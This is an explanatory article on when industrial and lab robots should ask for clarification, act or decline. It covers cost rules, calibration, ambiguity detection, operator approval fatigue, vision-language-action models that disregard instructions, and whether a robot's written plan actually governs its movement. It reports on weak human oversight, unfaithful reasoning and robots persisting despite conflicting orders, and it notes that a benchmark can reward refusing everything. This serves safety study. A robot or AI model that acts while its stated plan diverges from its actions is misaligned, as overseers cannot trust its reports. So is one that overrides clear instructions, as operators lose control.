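A robot that asks about everything would waste the time it was supposed to save. A simple rule compares the cost of a question with the loss it might prevent. Let p be the probability that the software's best reading of an instruction is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. If the operator always answers correctly, asking costs only c. The robot should therefore ask when:

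(1 − p)L > c

Suppose that a ruined part costs $2,000 and a question takes $5 of the operator's time. If p is 0.95, acting has an expected loss of $100, so the robot should ask. If p is 0.999, the expected loss is only $2, so it should act. The two options cost the same when:

p = 1 − c/L = 1 − 5/2,000 = 0.9975

For a piece of scrap worth $20, the break-even confidence is only 75%. A robot that asked whenever its confidence was below 90% would ask too often about scrap and too rarely about expensive parts.

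Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a more general version of this rule, which also chooses among possible questions. One test mixed an animal guessing game, where a correct answer earned 1 point, with medical diagnosis, where it earned 10. With a small penalty for each question, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. Across all tests, it matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. None of the tests involved a robot, but mistakes in workshops also vary in seriousness.

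The idea is much older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. It also cites research showing that how disruptive an interruption is depends on when it comes. A robot that asks a question before drilling usually causes less disruption than one that stops to ask with the bit in a half-finished hole.

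People seem to follow roughly the same rule. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 125 and 120 participants. In the second, participants read about requests such as fetching a pot from a cabinet or breaking down a door, and rated how likely they were to ask which one was meant. Uncertainty about the request raised the rating by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, while more serious consequences of a mistake raised it by only about 4.5. A robot that copied people's habits might give too little weight to the stakes.

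Asking is not always possible, so the robot also needs a rule for using a default or refusing. If R is the cost of refusing, such as the time a worker needs to do the job by hand, the choices are:

| Response | Expected cost | Operator present | Nobody available until morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a default or the best guess | (1 − p)L | $100 | $100 |
| Ask | c | $5 | $300 |
| Refuse the job | R | $60 | $60 |

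With p again at 0.95 and L at $2,000, the robot should ask during the day and refuse at night. If the part were worth only $200, the expected loss from guessing would be $10, and a default would be the cheapest choice at night. Many defaults are harmless because a wrong guess would lose so little.

Software also has to act on the result of this comparison. Bhar, Naim and colleagues (2025) argue in *COCORELI* that language-model systems often detect missing information but act anyway. Their system, which places screws, washers and other parts in a simulated construction task, can't act while a required value is missing and requests it instead. This is safer than telling a model to be careful, because the block doesn't depend on the model following that instruction.

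### Injuries and unreliable probabilities

The rule works for ruined parts, which a factory can reasonably weigh against working time, but it works badly for injuries. Suppose a factory sets the loss from a serious injury at $1,000,000 and a question to the operator costs $5. The rule then lets the robot act without asking whenever the chance of injury is below 5 in a million. If the operator becomes busier and a question costs $50, the limit rises to 50 in a million, but people near the robot would not accept the operator's workload as a reason for more danger.

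The risk of injury therefore needs a fixed limit, regardless of the cost of asking. For example, the drill should not start if a sensor detects a person in the danger zone, no matter how high the software's confidence in its interpretation of the instruction. The software can then use the cost rule to choose among the actions within that limit. Safeguards during motion still have to work even if the software has misinterpreted everything.

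The rule also needs a reliable value for p. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct in about 95% of the cases where it reports 95%. If a system reports 99.9% but is right only 95% of the time, it will calculate an expected loss of $2 per instruction and act without asking, when the true expected loss is $100. Over 1,000 such instructions, it would lose about $100,000 to avoid questions that would have cost $5,000.

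Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, report that models which judge possible robot actions are often overconfident, especially when an instruction is ambiguous. They address this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to estimate how reliable a model's scores are. For each new instruction, the method produces a set of options that should include a right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. If the set contains only one action, the robot carries it out, and if it contains several, the robot asks. If the only option is "none of the above", the robot requests help because it lacks the skill.

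This guarantee is an average over many cases, and it assumes that new jobs resemble the examples. A factory that calibrates the system on flat plates can't rely on the same figure for curved castings. A factory would also need about 3,000 test instructions without an error to show that a system is wrong less than once in 1,000 instructions. It will never have that many for rare jobs, so it should treat a reported probability of 99.9% with suspicion.

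### Noticing ambiguity and asking a useful question

A robot can apply the rule only if it notices that an instruction may have another meaning. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, tested this on 40 instructions, half of them ambiguous (which here includes vague and incomplete). Five differently prompted copies of a language model scored each instruction from 0 for clear to 10 for highly ambiguous. One copy looked for unclear wording, for example, and another for safety risks. Conformal prediction then turned the scores into a decision.

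| Model | Ambiguous instructions detected | Clear instructions recognized | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 82.5% |

Gemma detected all five instructions with unclear wording but only three of the five whose ambiguity created a safety risk. With so few examples, one different answer would noticeably change these results. Both models are small and old by late 2026 standards.

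The number of unnecessary questions would depend on how often people give ambiguous instructions. Suppose that 10 of every 100 instructions are ambiguous. At Gemma's rates, the system would on average flag 8.5 of them and miss 1.5. It would also flag 18 of the 90 clear instructions, so about two-thirds of its questions would be unnecessary.

Larger models can also fail to notice a second meaning. In Yeke and colleagues' tests of instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, six models withheld action in 41.3% of cases where the object was missing, but in only 2.6% where several objects fitted the description. When GPT-5.4 acted when it should not have, it most often picked one of the possible targets. Giving it more time to reason made it withhold action less often.

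The large improvement from better prompts is hard to interpret. The correct response to every instruction in the test was to hold back, so a robot that refused everything would have scored 100%. The test did not measure whether the prompted model would still obey a clear order.

Once a robot has noticed an ambiguity, it has to choose a question that the operator can answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, studied requests such as "bring me a drink" in 120 scenes with several possible objects. Their method calculates how much each question would reduce the uncertainty:

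IG(a) = H(C) − H(C | a)

H(C) is the uncertainty about which object in the set C the speaker wants, and H(C | a) is the average uncertainty left after an answer about feature a, such as color. With four equally likely plates, H(C) is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two plates are red and two are gray, an answer about color removes 1 bit and leaves two plates. If each plate has a different part number, an answer giving the number removes both bits.

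When two features were equally informative, the software chose the one that people found easier to remember. The researchers had collected these preferences from 1,200 people, who generally ranked text and color high and material and size low. They then tested whether a single question and answer led to the right object:

| Who chose the question | Right object identified |
|---|---|
| The model, with no restrictions | 79.4% |
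| The model, limited to one feature | 73.7% |
| Terashima and colleagues' method | 88.5% |

All three versions used the same model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, so the wording and choice of question made a substantial difference. The method asked, for example, "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?", while the version limited to one feature asked only which color the person wanted. The test left out objects that the model had failed to detect and covered only everyday items, so accuracy in a workshop could be lower.

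Factory parts often look identical, so asking the operator about color is useless for, say, three identical holes in a steel plate. Numbering the holes on a screen or shining a light on each one would work better. If the distinguishing details are out of view, the robot can move its camera before it asks, as in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026).

These results also expose a weakness in the rule for asking, which assumes that the answer is always right. Let q be the probability that the robot chooses correctly after hearing the answer. Acting without a question has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, while asking has a total expected cost of c + (1 − q)L. The robot should therefore ask when:

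(q − p)L > c

In Terashima and colleagues' scenes, the robot began with several equally likely objects, so asking even an imperfect question greatly improved its choice. But if the robot is already 95% sure and a question leads to the right choice only 88.5% of the time, blindly following the answer makes a wrong choice more likely. When an answer contradicts strong evidence, the robot should ask again or show the operator the conflict.

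### Operators who approve without reading

Many systems ask the operator to approve a finished plan rather than answer a specific question. This protects the plate only if the operator reads the plan. If the operator always presses "yes", the robot's chance of being right doesn't change (q equals p), and the question takes time without preventing any loss.

The best evidence on asking operators for approval comes from software agents, which ask people to approve commands on a computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the request for approval did not give the user enough information to judge it; some reports fall into both groups. The requests often showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A robot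 that asks an operator to approve a page of RAPID code has the same fault.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how people who see request after request stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. This could easily happen in a workshop. If a robot asks for approval 200 times a day and one plan in 200 is wrong, the operator will see only about one bad plan a day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. Logged approvals are therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the plans.

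Automatic corrections can have the same effect. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study admitted to "being kind of lazy" about the suggested fixes and planned to press the buttons again if the code still didn't work. The separate checks could still catch a collision in that person's program, but not a hole in the wrong place, which is the kind of mistake that needs a person's attention.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. This way of supervising can work well for software, where people can undo many mistakes. But interrupting a robot is a poor substitute for checking its plan before it drills, because the bit may have ruined the part by the time the operator reacts.

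The best remedy is to ask for approval less often and to make each request harder to answer without thinking. If the depth is uncertain, the screen can show the question "10 mm or 20 mm?" instead of the whole plan with a "yes" button. The operator can still choose carelessly, but has to look at the uncertain value. For an expensive part, the software could leave the field blank and require the operator to enter the depth from the drawing.

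Pictures may help when words are hard to check. *CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks questions about household tasks, such as tidying a desk, and then shows a picture of the intended result. Participants rated how well the pictures matched their intentions at an average of 2.90 out of 5, compared with 1.40 for a model that did not ask questions. Only six people took part, and 2.90 is still a mediocre score.

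In a factory, both the picture and any written summary should come from the plan that the robot will execute. A simulator can mark the planned hole on a camera image of the real plate, so that the operator can see whether the hole is in the wrong corner. Its depth would be much harder to judge from the image, so the screen should also show the depth as a number.

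## Robots trained to turn words directly into motion

A screen can show the planned depth of a hole only if the software has a plan that specifies a depth. A vision-language-action model can work without such a plan because it learns to produce movements from recordings of people doing the job. This is an advantage because every formal plan covers only what its designers thought of. If their drilling skill doesn't account for chips wrapping around the bit, the plan can't deal with them, but a machinist demonstrating the job will back the drill out from habit.

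A demonstration can contain details that a verbal instruction leaves out. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes teaching a two-armed robot to put bags of accessories into boxes at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany. The demonstrators gripped each bag where it was empty and pushed down anything that stuck out of the box. Neither habit is in the instruction "Put the bag in the box", but a trained model can copy both without a programmer having to notice them and write them down.

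The model also receives new camera images as it works, so it can adjust if a part slips. It has no fixed list of actions, so an operator can say "deburr the hole" without waiting for a programmer to add a command. The model may still do the job badly if nothing in its training resembles deburring.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable model of this type. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it succeeded 93% of the time at closing the lid of a toolbox and 52% of the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, while an earlier model scored 0% on both. Sweeping is hard to describe as skills and parameters because each stroke depends on where the last one left the dirt.

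凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot running the model at two Mercedes-Benz plants picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into the order the production line needed, with a 96% success rate. The companies did not disclose how many trials there were or how long they lasted. If the figure applies to single brackets, the robot would get about 40 in every 1,000 wrong.

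The robot maker Nomagic says its model halved how often people in warehouses had to step in because of the robot (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*). Neither trial tested what the robot does with an unclear instruction.

### How the network produces a movement

*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes the usual design, which joins two networks. A vision-language model converts the latest camera images and the instruction into lists of numbers. An action generator then refines random numbers, typically in 5 to 10 steps, into a "chunk" of 10 to 50 future actions. In one common format, each action is six numbers for the arm's movement and a command for the gripper.

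The robot carries out the chunk, takes new images and repeats the process, while the instruction stays the same. The model π0, for example, produces a new chunk every half second. An arm moving at 250 millimeters per second can therefore travel 125 millimeters before the network uses a new image.

Training uses demonstrations, each of which combines camera images, an instruction and the movements that a person made, often by remote control. A program adjusts the network until its movements resemble the person's. The result is a policy:

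π(a | v, ℓ)

This is the probability of action a, given the images v and the instruction ℓ.

### Where the unstated choices come from

If every demonstration of "drill a hole" went 12 millimeters deep, the trained robot would probably drill to about 12 millimeters. That depth would act as a default, though no one chose it as one or wrote it down. If half the demonstrations went to 10 millimeters and half to 20, the depth might depend on some detail of the plate's appearance. It might even depend on the random numbers the action generator starts from, so that the same order in the same scene produced holes of different depths.

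Some of a robot's choices come from what is easy to demonstrate. People packing the Siemens bags would shake them to settle the contents and curl them to fit the box. Zhu and colleagues dropped both movements because they were hard to perform consistently by remote control, and shaking was also difficult for a model with no memory of what it had just done. The demonstrators instead lifted each bag and let gravity settle the contents, and the robot learned this compromise.

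Learning this one task took 2,535 demonstrations at the factory, or about 10 hours of recordings. The final success rate still fell short of the team's expectations. In 65% of the failed attempts the researchers analyzed, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot took more than one bag. These were failures of vision and handling. The robot had only one job, so the trial provides little evidence of how well it would follow different instructions.

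A model can also learn a position when its trainers wanted it to learn an object. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a model that put a can of soup in a basket correctly until they moved the basket 5 centimeters to the left. The model then dropped the soup on the floor.

The researchers recorded a network's internal activity during one task and copied it into the network during another. With the model π0.5, the arm followed the path of the copied task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated runs. They repeated the experiment on a physical arm after moving the object from the copied task by 10 to 15 centimeters. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position. Without the copied activity, it went to the new position. The experiment suggests that part of the network stores movements as routes to fixed places, although the normal model can still adapt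 when an object moves.

### Whether the instruction affects the movement

A robot can appear to obey an instruction when the scene alone would have prompted the same action. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training one version of a model normally and another on images without instructions. The tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer.

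| LIBERO task set | Trained with instructions | Trained on images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long sets, each scene has only one task, so a robot can identify the task from the scene without the instruction. In the Goal set, the same scene allows several tasks, such as putting the bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The set has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a robot would score by picking one at random.

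Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains after seeing the images v. I(ℓ; a | v) is the information that the instruction and the action a share beyond what the images show. If a plate on the bench always comes with the instruction to drill it, both quantities are zero, and a network trained on such recordings does not need to learn what "drill" means.

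The images-only model shows what the training data make possible, not what a normally trained model does. In fact, the normal model's 97.4% on the Goal set is good evidence that it used the instruction when it had to. Grant and colleagues came closer to the practical question by taking models already trained with instructions and changing the wording at test time. These are their success rates with the correct instruction and with none:

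| Model | Object set, correct | Object set, empty | Goal set, correct | Goal set, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

All four models depended on the instruction far more when the scene left the goal open, but they differed greatly when the scene made the goal clear. A fifth model, SmolVLA, fell from 89.2% to 0% on the Object set without an instruction. The claim that these models ignore language is therefore too simple.

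When the instruction named the wrong object, GR00T N1.5 still completed the original task in 50% of runs on the Object set. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 runs (96.7%), compared with 86.7% when told to do it. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from each network's internal activity with more than 99% accuracy, so the networks contained this information even though it often had little effect on the arm.

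A factory that has drilled every plate at a certain bench would produce training data much like the Object set. A robot trained on that data might respond to "don't drill this one" by drilling it. Recording several different jobs with the same plate should help, because the words would then determine which movement was right.

Lian and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new recordings. Their training method rewards the network when its actions carry information about the instruction that the scene alone does not provide. On a separate set of simulated tasks, the method raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%.

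### Failing a task and declining it

Suppose an operator tells a robot to put a screw in a hole that doesn't exist in a metal plate. The robot may keep still, or it may press the screw against the metal, damage the plate and drop the screw. A success rate counts these outcomes as the same because neither leaves a screw in the plate.

For *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) altered LIBERO instructions to create 1,413 simulated tasks with contradictory orders, missing objects, false descriptions of where things were, or physically impossible actions. Each task had two versions, one with only the altered instruction and one that also asked the model to check the premises and hold back if they conflicted. They ran every version from five starting positions on each of eight models.

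They also ran the original, valid task from the same starting position. If a model completed the valid task but not the altered one, they could compare the two movements. One measure was how far the gripper moved toward the original target:

approach ratio = approach in the altered task / approach in the valid task

A ratio of 0% means that the gripper never got closer to the target, and the researchers capped the ratio at 100%. These are the results without the request to check:

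| Model | Valid task completed | Original goal completed despite the conflict | Average approach ratio in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% | 68.7% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% | 74.1% |
| π0 | 93.1% | 57.6% | 68.8% |
| UniVLA | 84.1% | 59.5% | 70.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% | 67.7% |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% | 64.0% |
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% | 58.6% |

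Completion of the original goal fell by between 17.3 percentage points (π0.5) and 56.2 (OpenVLA). OpenVLA still moved most of its normal distance toward the object in a typical failed run, so it was less cautious than its completion rate alone suggests. If its gripper normally moved 30 centimeters toward an object, its ratio of 68.7% means that it still moved more than 20. With a spinning drill in place of the gripper, that could be far enough to reach the plate.

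The failed runs also showed little sign of the robot slowing down or stopping. The strength of its actions fell by an average of only 13.3% to 37.0%, depending on the model, whereas a fall of 100% would mean the robot was motionless. The paths during the first 20 actions also resembled those in the valid tasks, though this is weaker evidence because both runs began in the same position. Hou and colleagues call this pattern "Failed Persistence" and note that results varied widely, so it does not describe every failure.

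Contradictory instructions had almost no effect on π0.5, which still completed the original goal in 93.8% of tasks, compared with 95.0% when the instructions made sense.

Asking the models to check the premises did not help consistently. It reduced π0-FAST's completion rate by 20.8 percentage points on conflicting tasks and by 38.8 on valid ones. For OpenVLA, the reductions were 5.4 and 20.2 points. The request made both models worse overall without making them more selective. Better prompts worked well for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 in Yeke and colleagues' tests, probably because that model answers in text. A network trained only to produce movements may never have learned to connect a warning with keeping still.

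The eight models had no separate output for declining a task, and the usual training demonstrations contain only tasks that someone carries out. Hou and colleagues cite a 2025 project that trained a model to detect false premises and offer a clarification or correction before moving. Models can therefore be trained to decline tasks, but a buyer can't infer this ability from a high success rate on valid tasks.

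None of these tests involved drilling or tightening screws, and picking up the wrong bowl in a simulation does no damage. The tasks in *On the Efficiency of LoRA Fine-Tuning for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) are closer to factory work. They include inserting bolts, choosing the right bolt from a tray and pressing a bearing into its housing, but not tightening anything to a set torque.

The models also change quickly, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 was not among those tested. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind released a safety test alongside it, in which a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of attempts to trick a robot into breaking its safety rules. That test concerns deliberate attacks rather than honest mistakes, such as an operator wrongly believing that the plate has a hole.

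### Models that write a plan before moving

Some newer models first write a few lines of reasoning, such as "The screw goes in the left plate, so move to the left plate," and then produce the movement. This seems to combine the flexibility of a trained network with a plan that people can check, though the plan protects the plate only if it determines how the arm moves.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the network arrived at its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, a robot might drill more accurately after writing a plan even if it doesn't follow the plan.

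There is good evidence that a model's written reasoning can control its movement, at least in DeepThinkVLA. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), researchers gave the model instructions that named the wrong object, which lowered its success rate on the LIBERO Goal set. They then kept the wrong instruction but replaced the model's reasoning with the reasoning it had written for the correct one. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. An operator could therefore correct the robot's movement by correcting its written reasoning, but an error in that reasoning could also make the robot move incorrectly.

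Other models give less reason for confidence. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of a self-driving model on 200 road scenes and found that additional training often improved the planned path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. *Do What You Say* (2025) found that most failures in robots that plan in text came from movements that did not carry out the plan. An operator could therefore approve a correct plan and the robot could still move to the wrong hole.

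Changing something that the text relies on is a better test than checking that the text matches the movement, because the network may have produced a matching movement for another reason. In one of Foutter and colleagues' examples, a car changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road, so it should stay in its lane if the researchers remove the tree from the picture. If a drilling robot's text reads "the plate is clamped, so drilling can start", a tester could open the clamp in a simulation and see whether the drill still starts.

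*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) proposes two measurements for models whose plan is a list of positions for the arm. One changes a position and compares the effect on the movement with the variation that random numbers cause anyway. The other erases the plan and measures the loss of success:

U = SR(P) − SR(P̃)

SR(P) is the success rate with the plan, and SR(P̃) is the rate without it. If a robot succeeds in 90% of trials with its plan and 89% without it, the plan contributes almost nothing, however sensible it looks. The paper cautions that neither measurement is sufficient alone.

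Engineers can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving the network a smaller task. Yao and colleagues describe systems in which a trained model predicts only an intermediate goal, such as where to grasp a part, and a conventional motion planner calculates the joint movements. The planner has to use that goal, so a person or program that checks it is checking something that controls the arm. Gemini Robotics 2.5 also had a more limited role at Mercedes-Benz than its success rate might suggest, because it moved the arms and hands while a separate model kept track of the workflow.

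This division suits the drilling job because a trained network could pick an awkwardly placed plate out of a bin and leave the drilling to a skill with a required depth. A written plan doesn't give the same protection if it only repeats the operator's words. With the plan "Move to the plate and drill the hole", the network may move perfectly, but it will still take the depth from its demonstrations.
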